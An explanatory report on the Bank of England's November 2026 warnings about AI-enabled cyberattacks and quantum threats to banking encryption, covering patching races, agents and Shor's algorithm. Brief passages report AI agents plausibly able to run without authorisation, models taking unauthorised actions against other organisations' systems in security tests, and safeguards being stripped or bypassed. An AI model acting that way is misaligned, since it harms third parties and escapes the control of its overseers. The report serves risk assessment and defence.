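# AI and quantum computing as cyber threats in the Bank of England's November 2026 Financial Stability Report

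## What did the Bank of England report in November 2026?

On 26 November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) warned that advances in artificial intelligence had made cyberattacks a more prominent threat to the stability of the UK financial system. It also warned that quantum computers, which calculate by using the behaviour of matter at very small scales, could eventually break the encryption that banks, payment systems and most of the internet rely on. Both warnings appeared in the Bank's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the committee's twice-yearly public assessment of risks to the financial system as a whole.

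AI models can already find and exploit flaws in software, and the committee warned in November about this growing risk. The quantum threat depends on large quantum computers, which the Bank treats as a future development. But replacing the encryption inside a bank takes years, so the work has to start well before those computers arrive.

"Financial stability" here means that households and businesses can keep making payments, borrowing, saving, investing and insuring themselves, in bad times as well as good. Thieves can rob a bank's customers online and do the bank real harm without threatening the country's financial stability.

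### The committee and its powers

The Bank of England Act 1998, as amended by Parliament in 2012 after the global financial crisis, sets out the FPC's duties. The committee's main task is to identify and monitor systemic risks (risks to the financial system as a whole) and to act to remove or reduce them. The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* lists twelve voting members: the Governor, Andrew Bailey; four deputy governors; the Bank's executive director for financial stability strategy and risk; the chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets; and five members from outside the Bank. A Treasury official attends without a vote.

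The committee has less power to compel action than its warnings might suggest. Its strongest instrument is the Direction, a binding order to the FCA or to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers. The FPC can give Directions only on subjects that Parliament has specified. It can make Recommendations to almost anyone on almost any subject. Recipients may decline them, but the PRA and FCA must explain why if they do. The committee also sets the rate of the countercyclical capital buffer, which is capital that banks build up in ordinary times so that they can draw on it in a crisis.

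The annex to the December 2025 edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) has examples of all of these. A Direction to the PRA governs the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total exposures and has a minimum of 3.25%. The buffer rate stood at 2%. In June 2025 the FPC recommended that the PRA and FCA aim to limit mortgages of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income to 15% of new lending across the market, while letting individual lenders exceed that share. The PRA then offered lenders an opt-out from the 15% limit in its own rulebook. Usually, as here, the FPC addresses the regulator, and the regulator's rule binds the lender. This can be slow. In March 2023 the FPC recommended that the Pensions Regulator be given a remit to consider financial stability, and in November 2025 the annex still listed that Recommendation as outstanding.

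Neither of the two Recommendations then outstanding concerned cyberattacks or encryption. The committee mostly addresses those subjects by publishing judgements. For example, it "supports" further action by firms, "strongly endorses" a statement by other authorities, and writes that boards "should" take certain steps. A bank would not break a rule merely by disregarding such a statement.

Firms would still be unwise to disregard the FPC's judgement. The deputy governor who runs the PRA and the head of the FCA both sit on the FPC, and their organisations supervise the same banks under binding rules on operational risk. The Bank itself supervises financial market infrastructure, the shared systems through which firms clear and settle payments, trades and securities. The FPC's judgement is therefore a fair guide to what a supervisor will ask about at the next meeting. The joint guidance on cyber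 risk that the Bank, PRA and FCA have put out for consultation also relies on existing rules. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), it clarifies how existing requirements apply to cyber security and adds no new ones.

### Terms needed to read the warning

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models available at a given time. In July 2026 the Bank's examples were Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so comparing the July and November reports partly means comparing different models under one name. These are general-purpose models that don't need to be built for hacking, because a model that is good at writing and repairing software is, for much the same reasons, good at finding flaws in it.

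An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. An ordinary chatbot can describe a fault in a program, but an agent can also open the code, write a test, run it, read the error message, change its approach and try again, for hours if necessary. In July the Bank of England said that agents, though not new, had become more reliable and could finish longer and more complicated software tasks on their own.

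A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and runs the model for users on its own computers, so it can watch for misuse, refuse requests or close accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it themselves, so its developer cannot monitor or stop its use. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but the Bank, citing the UK's AI Security Institute, said in July that users can often remove such safeguards easily.

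Operational resilience is the ability to prevent, withstand and recover from disruption while continuing to provide vital services. It differs from the financial resilience that bank capital provides. A bank with ample capital can still be unable to pay out its customers' wages if its computers are down. A botched software update can cause such an outage, as can an attack. This matters for the AI warning because firms have to make more updates when AI finds more flaws.

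The quantum warning concerns public-key cryptography, which secures online banking and payments, according to a Reuters description used in The News International's *Bank of England urges lenders to upgrade quantum security without delay* (2026). Older forms of encryption use one secret key that both sides must share beforehand, which is impractical for a bank with millions of customers connecting from unfamiliar phones. In public-key cryptography, each party has a public key that anyone may know and a matching private key that only its owner holds. An ordinary computer would take impossibly long to work out the private key from the public one. When a customer opens a banking app, the phone and the bank's server typically use public-key methods to agree on a new secret key, then encrypt the rest of the session with it.

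The same kind of key pair also makes digital signatures possible. The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature is genuine and that the message hasn't been altered since. Signatures let a phone check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor, a payment system check that an instruction came from a member bank, and a server check that a software update came from its supplier. Someone who could compute private keys from public ones could therefore eavesdrop and, worse, send payment instructions that the receiving system could not distinguish from real ones.

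The intended replacement is post-quantum cryptography, which cryptographers have designed to run on ordinary computers and resist attack by quantum computers. To adopt it, a bank needs to know where it uses its present encryption. In a large institution that may be thousands of places, some of them inside products bought from other companies.

### What the committee said about AI

In November the Bank of England warned that the rapid development of AI was increasing cyber security risks, according to a Chinese-language story by the news agency Cailian Press on the financial portal Eastmoney (东方财富网, *英国央行拟下调银行资本要求 并警示AI热潮背后的债务风险*, 2026). Business Quarter reported that the Bank also planned to include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 stress test. The fullest account of the reasoning behind such a warning is the chapter on frontier AI that the Bank had published in July.

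In that chapter the committee described the leading models as closed, with access either restricted to trusted users or subject to guardrails. It thought these limits might give defenders more time but were unlikely to prevent misuse indefinitely. It called open-weight models "an important medium-term issue" and cited evidence that they may lag the most advanced closed models by only four to eight months. On that estimate, open-weight models would match the best closed models of early July between November 2026 and March 2027.

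The July assessment rested largely on tests and software companies' reports of how many flaws AI had found for them. The committee had mainly one finding on whether agents might act against their operators' wishes. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had concluded in May that agents inside leading AI companies plausibly had the means to start running without authorisation, though not robustly. This widens the set of possible culprits, because an agent that its operator cannot control may cause damage without any criminal having asked for it.

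The July chapter discusses cyber risk and operational risk together because the committee reasons that AI raises both. Attackers with better tools can find and exploit weaknesses faster, so firms must find, test and install fixes faster too. Hurried changes to connected systems also cause failures, so some of the added risk would remain even if firms always fixed weaknesses before attackers could exploit them.

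In July the committee judged that progress since December presented "a significant increase in the risks to financial stability" from cyber and operational vulnerabilities, but it did not quantify the increase. Cailian Press reported that the Bank warned in November of a growing risk, but its account gives no figure either. Neither judgement gives the probability of a system-wide cyber crisis next year.

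The November warning about attacks concerns one of four ways the FPC had assessed earlier in 2026 in which AI might affect financial stability, the cyber threat from outside. The other three were the core decisions of banks and insurers, trading in financial markets, and dependence on the companies that supply AI. The committee also warned in November that heavier borrowing to build AI infrastructure could add to losses in the financial system. It kept its benchmark for bank capital at 13% of risk-weighted assets, as Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026) reported, while planning to reduce the extra capital that banks hold against their UK business.

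### What it said about quantum computing

The Cailian Press story on 东方财富网 is also the fullest press account of what the November text says about encryption. In its translation, the Bank says that cyber threats are growing in scale and sophistication and that firms' protection has to keep pace. It adds that quantum computing could, in the longer run, break widely used cryptographic algorithms. The Bank therefore says that an orderly move to post-quantum cryptography has become a priority and that firms need to take it into account in their current actions and decisions.

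The last clause matters in practice because a bank that signs a ten-year contract for a new payments platform in 2027 is in effect also choosing the encryption it will use in the 2030s. The word "orderly" matters too, because replacing encryption in a hurry creates operational risk for the same reason that hurried software repairs do.

Cailian Press also reported that this was the first time the Bank had used its half-yearly report to ask financial firms to prioritise updating their core cryptographic algorithms, which is true at most in a narrow sense. In the operational resilience chapter of its December 2025 report, the Bank had already written that large-scale quantum computing could undermine public-key cryptography, on which "many computer systems, including financial software" depend. It pointed firms to the migration timelines of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's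 technical authority on cyber security. It also argued for "preparing and planning" for the change "now", starting by mapping the software and hardware behind key services and how they depend on one another.

Neither the danger nor the advice to start was new in November 2026, but the priority given to the move appears to be. In December 2025 the FPC described the benefit of early planning in two or three sentences deep in a long document, and supported action on "emerging risks from AI and quantum computing". In November 2026, if the translation is faithful, it called the move itself a priority. The Chinese word that Cailian Press used for "ask" (要求) can equally mean "require", but an FPC judgement is not binding.

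Later stories went further than Cailian Press's account of the November report, which described post-quantum upgrades as a priority but gave no date. On 5 December, 中财网's *AI威胁银行加密安全 英央行敦促加速后量子升级* (2026) reported that the FPC had explicitly called on key banks to speed up their upgrades, and that the Bank wanted systemically important banks to upgrade sooner than the 2031 date in official guidance. By then the Bank had met lenders to urge them to act faster, after news of AI discoveries about encryption.

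### How the message changed within a year

The online summary of the December 2025 edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) treats AI mainly as a question for investors. It discusses stretched share prices and the debt that AI companies were taking on, and attributes the likelihood of cyberattacks to geopolitical tension. The possibility that new technologies, including AI, may increase what attackers can do appears only in the later chapter on operational resilience.

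Seven months later, the July edition gave AI-enabled attack its own chapter. The edition came out on 7 July 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report*, 2026), and the committee had finished its main sections on 26 June, so the chapter describes AI as it stood in the spring and early summer. Neither the July summary nor that chapter's discussion of cyber risk mentions quantum computing. Coverage of encryption was therefore uneven over the year, with a planning note in December, nothing in the main cyber discussion in July, and priority status in November.

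| Edition | AI-enabled attacks | Quantum computing | Action sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | New technologies, including AI, may increase attackers' capabilities; geopolitical tension is the main driver of attacks | Could in future undermine public-key cryptography | Build resilience to disruption; prepare and plan now for post-quantum cryptography |
| July 2026 | Rapid progress in frontier AI significantly increases cyber and operational risks | Absent from the summary and from the discussion of cyber risk | Act on the authorities' joint statement of May 2026; find and repair software flaws faster; review whether recovery plans and key suppliers are resilient enough |
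| November 2026 | Rapid development of AI brings growing risks to cyber security (from 东方财富网) | Could in the longer run break widely used encryption (from the translation in 东方财富网) | Treat an orderly move to post-quantum cryptography as a priority in present decisions; authorities to put a frontier AI scenario in the 2027 stress test (from Business Quarter) |

The July chapter was most likely about the capabilities that Mythos Preview and its rivals had just demonstrated, so the middle column does not indicate a change of mind about quantum physics.

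### What financial firms themselves fear

The Bank also asks firms twice a year, in its Systemic Risk Survey, to name their top five risks to the UK financial system and the single biggest one. In the second half of 2025, 86% of respondents put cyberattack in their top five, which the Bank said was a record. In the first half of 2026, 82% did so, and 26% named cyber risk as the single biggest risk, making it the second most common answer to that question.

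The share of respondents listing the risk fell by four percentage points, even though the committee announced a significant rise in the risk. Timing explains some of this, because the Bank of England conducted the 2026 survey before the announcement of the models that prompted its July chapter. The question also can't register much additional worry when more than four in five respondents already list a risk. It measures how common the worry is, not how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do.

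A separate survey by the Bank and the FCA is closer to the subject of the November warning. It covered each firm's own exposure, whereas the Systemic Risk Survey covers the whole system. Business Quarter reported that 88% of responding firms expected the cyber security capabilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risk profile over the following two years. That impact could include benefits, since the same capabilities can help a firm defend itself, and the figure doesn't separate moderate answers from high ones.

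## How does frontier AI change the threat of cyberattacks on financial firms?

Frontier AI lets attackers find flaws in banks' software and trick banks' staff faster, more often, and with less money and expertise. Criminals were doing both long before they had AI models. The Governor of the Bank of England wrote in a letter to Dame Meg Hillier MP that cyber risk was not new, but that frontier AI might change its "speed, scale and economics". He added that firms should not treat the change as a minor extension of the existing threat, or assume that the change was over.

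### From a flaw to an attack

To break into a bank through its software, an attacker needs a flaw, a mistake in the code that lets an outsider do something the programmers never intended. Human experts search slowly and tend to concentrate on the parts of a program where they expect to find flaws. An AI model can search the whole program, including old code that nobody has looked at in years. In July the Bank of England gave the examples of long-standing flaws that a model had found in OpenBSD, an operating system built with security in mind, and in FFmpeg, a widely used and heavily tested software library. By 22 May Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to identify 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone may read, and had reported 1,596 of them, about 7%, to the people who maintain the programs. The larger number overstates how many flaws an attacker could have used,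 because some possible flaws may turn out not to be real when checked.

To do harm with a flaw, an attacker has to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to achieve something on a real machine. Attackers often have to combine several flaws, because the first may give access only to an unimportant part of the network. Few people can do this well, which is one reason most published flaws never lead to attacks. AI models can now do much of this work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, gave GPT-5.5 a difficult exercise in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original code. The model finished in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, while a human expert needed around 12 hours.

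Many attacks target people instead. An attacker who persuades an employee to give away a password or pay a false invoice doesn't need a software exploit. Language models can write fluent messages in almost any language and tailor them to the recipient's job and colleagues, and other AI systems can imitate a voice on the telephone. Clumsy English used to give many frauds away, but staff can no longer count on that. The added danger is harder to estimate than a model's ability to find software flaws, because the AISI tests that the Bank cited in July were about software and networks.

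AI also lets one attacker run many attempts at once. This makes even unreliable models useful, because the attacker has to get in only once. METR estimated that the latest models had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a human expert 16 hours. If attempts at that success rate were independent, five of them would produce at least one success 97% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that fails at a task will often fail again for the same reason. Failed attempts may also set off alarms.

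Officials tend to mention speed, scale, cost and skill together, but the evidence for each differs. It is clearest for speed, where it comes from timings like AISI's. The evidence for scale includes counts like Anthropic's, which show how many flaws a well-funded company can find but not how many a criminal group can use. The evidence on cost is less settled. The Bank of England noted that the leading closed models can be expensive to run at length, which may hold back poorer attackers for now, although prices have fallen over time.

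The authorities differ in how firmly they say that frontier AI lowers the skill attackers need. *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, states that frontier models reduce the expertise needed for sophisticated attacks. The Bank of England wrote in July only that the models could "conceivably" widen the range of attackers. The difference matters because a lower skill requirement creates new attackers, in addition to the existing ones who benefit from greater speed.

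### The race to fix a flaw

When a software company publishes a fix, it also reveals that the flaw exists. Attackers can compare the new version of the program with the old one to see what changed, so a bank has to install the fix before somebody builds an exploit. The PRA, the FCA and the Bank of England all said in November that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026).

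Suppose a bank needs 14 days to test and install a fix, and attackers need 30 days to build a working exploit. The bank finishes with 16 days to spare. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days, the bank is exposed to each flaw for 12 days, even though it installs fixes as quickly as before.

| Illustrative case | Days the bank needs to install the fix | Days attackers need to exploit the flaw | Days of exposure |
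|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 14 | 30 | 0 |
| AI speeds up attackers only | 14 | 2 | 12 |
| Bank then halves its own time | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Bank matches the attackers | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The number of flaws also matters. With ten such flaws a month and 12 days of exposure on each, the bank has on average four open at any moment. If AI also doubles the number of flaws found, it has eight. To break in through an open flaw, an attacker still has to reach the affected system and get past the bank's other defences. But the example assumes that attackers and the bank learn of each flaw on the same day. If attackers find it first, the exposure begins before the bank has a fix to install.

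The number of fixes has grown. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported fixing 423 bugs in one month, around 20 times its normal rate. The security company Palo Alto Networks usually listed fewer than five flaws in its monthly update, but in May 2026 it listed 26 and said that AI models scanning its own code had found most of them. The Bank of England expects financial firms to have to patch substantially more often, whether attackers or defenders gain the advantage.

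Patching quickly is hard because a bank's staff must check that a reported flaw is real, judge how serious it is, find every system that contains the faulty software, give the job to the right team, prepare the fix, test it and install it on live systems. A team in a hurry will be tempted to shorten the testing. Suppose, again for illustration, that a bank makes 100 changes a month and 1% of them cause an outage, so that it has one outage a month. If new flaws force it to make 300 changes a month, and shorter tests raise the failure rate to 2%, it will have six outages a month. These outages can stop customers from paying their rent, just as a cyberattack can.

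UK Finance (2026), the trade body for British banks, also expects that faster patching could bring "change fatigue, testing constraints and outages". A bank can reduce this risk by rushing fixes only for the most dangerous flaws and testing the rest properly, but if it ranks the flaws badly, it may rush the wrong fixes. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), the FCA has asked firms whether they can rank flaws by how easily attackers could exploit them, whether attackers could combine them with others, and which services they would affect.

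### Open-weight models and agents

When attackers use open-weight models, defenders can't rely on the developer to help stop misuse. That help is incomplete even with closed models, since attackers may use prompts to get around a model's safeguards, take over a legitimate customer's account or steal the model's weights. Open-weight models lag closed ones by four to eight months, but they may become dangerous before they catch up, because they are cheaper to run and an attacker doesn't need the best model to break into a company that has neglected its software updates.

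Agents link the stages of an attack, so the number of attacks depends much less on the attacker's own working hours. METR's measurements give some idea of how fast agents are improving. In March 2025, it estimated that the length of software task a model could complete had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. By early 2026, it put the doubling time since 2023 at about four months.

An agent can also attack a system its operator never meant it to touch. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that advanced models took unauthorised actions against other organisations' systems during security tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI.

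Financial firms also run AI agents, and an attacker who tricked one could use its access. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) suggests that this access is still modest. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 80% of the firms that answered the detailed questions had deployed agents, but only 2% had deployed any with broad autonomy. At most 9% used agents for jobs such as executing trades or initiating payments, or planned to within the next year.

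When an AI agent asks a bank to move money on a customer's behalf, the bank has to establish whom the agent represents and what that person has authorised. A thief could exploit a mistake about either. Some institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

### Tests of what the models can do

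AISI's cyber evaluations are the most direct evidence of the models' abilities. Two years before the July report, models could complete only short, self-contained tasks. The latest models, with little human input, carried out multi-stage attacks that would have taken skilled professionals days. They also completed both of AISI's harder "cyber ranges", simulated attacks on small company networks, which no earlier model had managed.

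AISI tested the models directly, so there is no doubt that AI carried out the attacks, but it is unclear how far the results apply to a bank. The simulated networks had no active defenders to watch for odd behaviour, close accounts or disconnect machines, as staff at a large bank would. The Bank of England therefore wrote that success in these tests did not show that models could reliably attack well-defended targets.

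The tests could also understate what models can do. AISI estimates the longest task that a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task would take a person. The longest task in the set takes a person 12 hours, so the tests don't measure whether a model could complete one that takes a week. AISI also capped the amount of text that a model could read and write during a task, and a determined attacker could pay for more. AISI itself named several reasons why its results might be too low for the best models.

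Given these limits, a joint statement by the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury in May looks too strong. It said that the cyber capabilities of frontier models were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve". That is true of some tasks, such as the reverse engineering that GPT-5.5 did in ten minutes, but AISI's results don't show whether it is true of an entire attack on a defended bank.

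### Attacks outside the laboratory

Tests show what attackers could do with a model, but there is less evidence of what they have done. In July the Bank of England reported the NCSC's conclusion that frontier AI was already changing the cost, speed and scale of cyber operations, partly by helping attackers find weaknesses and write the code to exploit them. The Bank gave no count of attacks to support that conclusion.

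On 1 September Martin reported that software companies were issuing more fixes, but that nobody had yet observed widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws. This suggests that the increase in newly found flaws had not led to a comparable increase in break-ins by the end of the summer. It doesn't contradict the NCSC, because attackers can also use AI to exploit older flaws that firms haven't fixed, or to deceive staff.

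The day before, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that Andrew Bailey also chairs, had called the cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern" facing the global financial system. Bailey's letter asked firms to prepare for more severe scenarios, so it was more a warning about the future than a report of damage.

This evidence does not show how much AI contributed to real attacks, because that would require knowing what the same attackers would have done without it. It also does not measure losses at financial firms.

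### What firms expect

Business Quarter reported that 88% of firms expect frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risk within two years. The figure very probably comes from the survey that also asked about agents, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which the Bank of England and the FCA published on 26 October as the fourth in a series. DIGIT reported that the sample was 196 firms, including banks, insurers and investment firms, and that 105 of them completed the full questionnaire. So 88% would mean about 172 firms if all of them answered the question, or about 92 if it appeared only in the full version.

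Some 57% of respondents rated the current risk of someone exploiting AI-related cyber threats at scale as high or severe, and 80% gave the same rating for the next one to three years.

The respondents run the systems, so their opinions are informed, but they are not independent of the Bank's own view. By the time the survey came out, the authorities had spent months telling the same firms that frontier AI was dangerous, and a risk manager who rated the risk as low might have had to explain that to a supervisor. But the concern predates this year's models. In the equivalent 2024 survey, firms already rated cyber security as the greatest risk to the financial system from the use of AI.

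### Defenders have the same models

Some of the evidence for the threat also shows defenders finding and fixing flaws. When Mozilla fixes 423 bugs in a month, it closes that many possible ways into every browser that gets the update. Palo Alto Networks found most of its flaws by using AI models to examine its own products. If models can clear out old flaws faster than programmers add new ones, software could become safer than it was before, after a difficult transition.

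Defenders also have some advantages. A software company has its own source code, which outsiders often lack. AI developers have given trusted organisations early access to their strongest models, and the Bank of England thought in July that defenders might, for now, find frontier AI easier to use than attackers did. Yong expects the models to help defenders find flaws, detect threats and respond to incidents. The joint statement in May suggested that firms consider AI-enabled defences to keep up with attacks at machine speed.

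The Bank of England hesitates because attackers and defenders have different jobs. An attacker needs only one overlooked flaw and loses little if an exploit crashes, while a bank has to deal with a long list of flaws, in its own systems and its suppliers', without breaking anything that customers rely on. Even if a model greatly speeds up the search for flaws, the bank may still have to wait for a supplier's fix, a free weekend or the only engineer who understands a 30-year-old ledger. The search also takes preparation, and *Frontier AI*, the Bank of England's article for firms on "harness engineering", covers the software that a defender has to build around a model to use it in a controlled way.

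The Bank of England reported in July that the NCSC considers established good practice the most effective near-term defence against AI-enabled attacks: patching known flaws quickly, managing access, securing networks and preparing to respond and recover. A bank that already does these things well is therefore better protected than discussion of AI-enabled hacking might suggest.

But prompt patching is one of those good practices, and how quickly a bank has to patch depends on how fast attackers are. In the illustrative example, a bank that took 14 days was following good practice as long as attackers needed 30. It would now have to finish in 2 days to get the same protection from patching alone. If it still takes 14, it has to rely on its other defences for the remaining 12.

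## How could quantum computers break the encryption that finance relies on?

Public-key cryptography relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but nobody has found a way for an ordinary computer to recover sufficiently large primes from their product in a reasonable time. A large, reliable quantum computer could recover them in days. Nobody has built one, but researchers keep lowering their estimates of how large it would have to be.

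### Two problems that are hard to undo

To make a key for RSA, one of the oldest public-key systems, a bank's computer picks two secret primes, multiplies them and publishes the product, N. Anyone who knows the two primes can quickly work out the private key. If N is 21, an attacker can find 3 and 7 in a moment. Farkas (2026) explains in *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days* that in RSA-2048, a common version, N is 2,048 binary digits long, or up to 617 decimal digits. Mathematicians know much better methods than trying one divisor after another, but Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) note in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* that no known method lets an ordinary computer factor numbers of this size in a reasonable time.

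Elliptic-curve cryptography uses the points on a curve and a rule for adding two points to get a third. Everyone starts from the same public point, P. The private key is a secret number m, and the public key is the point Q you get by adding P to itself m times. A computer can find Q in a few hundred steps, even if m has 77 digits, by doubling P repeatedly and adding up the results it needs. The best known method for finding m from Q on an ordinary computer takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the length of the key.

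Because this problem is harder than factoring for ordinary computers, elliptic-curve keys can be much shorter. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) puts them at almost a tenth of the length of RSA keys with similar security. Short keys save time and memory on a phone, but breaking them takes a smaller quantum computer than breaking RSA keys does.

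### Finding the factors of 21

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could solve both problems. His algorithm turns factoring into a search for a period, the number of steps after which a sequence starts to repeat.

One way to factor 21 starts with picking a smaller number that shares no factor with it, such as 2. The next step is to divide each power of 2 by 21 and keep the remainder.

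| Exponent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| Remainder after dividing by 21 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The remainders repeat every six steps, so the period is 6. The sixth power, 64, leaves a remainder of 1, so 64 − 1 = 63 is a multiple of 21. Because 64 is 8 × 8, 63 is (8 − 1) × (8 + 1), or 7 × 9. Neither 7 nor 9 is a multiple of 21, but their product is, so each shares one prime factor with 21. The largest number that divides both 7 and 21 is 7, and the largest that divides both 9 and 21 is 3. Ordinary computers can find such common divisors quickly, even for numbers with hundreds of digits.

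Some starting numbers fail. The powers of 4 have a period of 3, which is odd, so the halving step doesn't work. The powers of 5 have a period of 6, but 5³ + 1 = 126 is a multiple of 21, so the result doesn't separate the primes. When a number fails, the attacker picks another. For 21, half of the possible choices work.

Finding the period is the hard part, because for RSA-2048 it can be hundreds of digits long. A quantum computer does this step using qubits, its basic units, each of which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Nine qubits can hold a combination of all 512 exponents from 0 to 511, and the computer calculates the remainders for all of them in one pass. But reading the result at this point would give only one exponent and its remainder, at random.

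Shor's algorithm therefore applies the quantum Fourier transform before the reading, which makes the possible results interfere like waves. Results that don't fit the period mostly cancel out. With a period of 6, the likely readings are close to multiples of 512 ÷ 6: 0, 85, 171, 256, 341 and 427. If the machine reads 427, an ordinary computer divides it by 512, finds that the result, about 0.834, is close to 5/6, and takes 6 as the period. A reading of 256 would give 1/2 and suggest a period of 2, but the attacker would see from the remainders that this is wrong and run the machine again.

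For elliptic curves, the machine adds *a* copies of P to *b* copies of Q. Since Q is *m* copies of P, the sum stays the same if *a* goes up by *m* and *b* goes down by 1. The machine uses this repetition to find *m*. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) contains computer-checked versions of the attacks on both RSA-2048 and P-256, a standard elliptic curve, so the remaining doubts are about building the machine, not the mathematics.

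### Why AES is much safer

Once both sides share a secret key, they usually encrypt the data itself with AES, which has no known hidden period for Shor's algorithm to find. The best general quantum attack on AES is Grover's algorithm, which speeds up a search through all possible keys. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and Grover's algorithm would find the right one in about 2⁶⁴ steps.

That is still far too many, because the steps have to run one after another. Even if each step took only a microsecond, which is very generous to the attacker, the search would last about 585,000 years. Sharing the work among 100 machines would make it only ten times faster. With a 256-bit key, the attacker would need about 2¹²⁸ steps.

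But an attacker may not have to break AES, because a phone and a bank usually agree on their AES key by public-key methods. An attacker who has recorded the whole session could use Shor's algorithm on the key exchange to obtain the AES key, then read the rest of the session.

### Copied data and forged signatures

Attackers can copy encrypted data today and wait for a quantum computer that can decrypt it, a strategy commonly called "harvest now, decrypt later" (Townsend, *Quantum and Cybersecurity*, 2026). A mortgage application may contain a customer's income, address history and passport, and a life insurer may hold medical records. Much of this will still be sensitive in 20 years, whereas a card number that expires in three years matters much less. If a bank changes its encryption later, that won't protect the copies attackers have already taken.

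The owner of the first capable machine would probably have to choose targets carefully. If breaking one RSA-2048 key takes five days, the machine can break about 73 a year. Some older systems protect many sessions with the same RSA key, so breaking one key could decrypt years of recorded sessions. Newer systems usually create a new elliptic-curve key for every session, so the attacker would have to break each one separately.

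Forged signatures become a danger only when a capable quantum computer exists, but the danger then starts immediately. An attacker could forge payment instructions and software updates. They could also defeat the checks that computers make on their operating systems at start-up, which Babbush and colleagues list as a use of elliptic-curve cryptography.

A forged software update would probably harm a bank more than a forged payment. Babbush and colleagues point out that traditional finance generally has several safeguards against a fraudulent payment, while a blockchain may offer no way to undo one. A bank can hold a suspicious payment or ask for confirmation, but a forged update could put the attacker's program on the computers that make those checks. Since a supplier may sign its updates with the same key for years, even a slow quantum computer would have time to break it.

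### How large the machine would have to be

Qubits are easily disturbed, and published estimates typically assume an error in about one of every thousand operations. Breaking RSA-2048 takes billions of operations in a row, so engineers plan to combine many physical qubits into each logical qubit and constantly detect and correct errors. A calculation that needs fewer than 2,000 logical qubits could therefore need a million physical ones.

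Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that the job would take 20 million noisy qubits. In May 2025, Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, cut this to less than a million with the same assumptions about the hardware: a square grid in which each qubit interacts only with its nearest neighbours, an error rate of 0.1%, and one round of error correction per microsecond. The calculation works roughly like this:

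- 1,280 logical qubits spend most of their time in storage, at 430 physical qubits each, for a total of 550,400.
- 131 logical qubits are in active use, at 1,352 physical qubits each, for a total of 177,112.
- The area for the main operations takes another 170,352.

The sum is 897,864 qubits, which Gidney rounded up to a million to leave some slack. Most of the saving came from three changes: arithmetic on smaller numbers that gives only approximate results, denser storage of idle qubits, and a more compact way to prepare the special states that the main operations use up. The smaller machine would need about nine 12-hour runs, or five days in all, compared with eight hours for the 2019 design.

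Babbush and colleagues estimated in 2026 that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic curve key in 18 to 23 minutes, almost 20 times fewer qubits than in earlier work. The team, mostly from Google, withheld its circuits to avoid helping attackers and published a cryptographic proof that it has circuits of the stated size. Other researchers are still publishing their circuits. *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs 1,333 logical qubits, down from 2,124 in an earlier design and not far above the 1,200 in Google's smallest version.

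Gidney saw no way to reduce the RSA estimate by another factor of ten without different assumptions about the hardware. Several groups have since changed the assumptions:

- *The Pinnacle Architecture with fixed connectivity of degree eight* (2026) arrives at 120,820 physical qubits for RSA-2048, if each qubit can connect to eight others, some of them far away.
- Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, use atoms that lasers hold and move around. Their smallest machines would be very slow, and even one with 102,000 atoms would take 97 days to break RSA-2048.
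- Pappalardo and colleagues, mainly from the company Alice & Bob, need only 22,593 "cat qubits", a type of superconducting qubit with strong built-in protection against one kind of error, the bit flip. The company's estimate in 2023 was 350,000, according to Farkas.

| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Grid with nearest-neighbour connections |
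| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Same |
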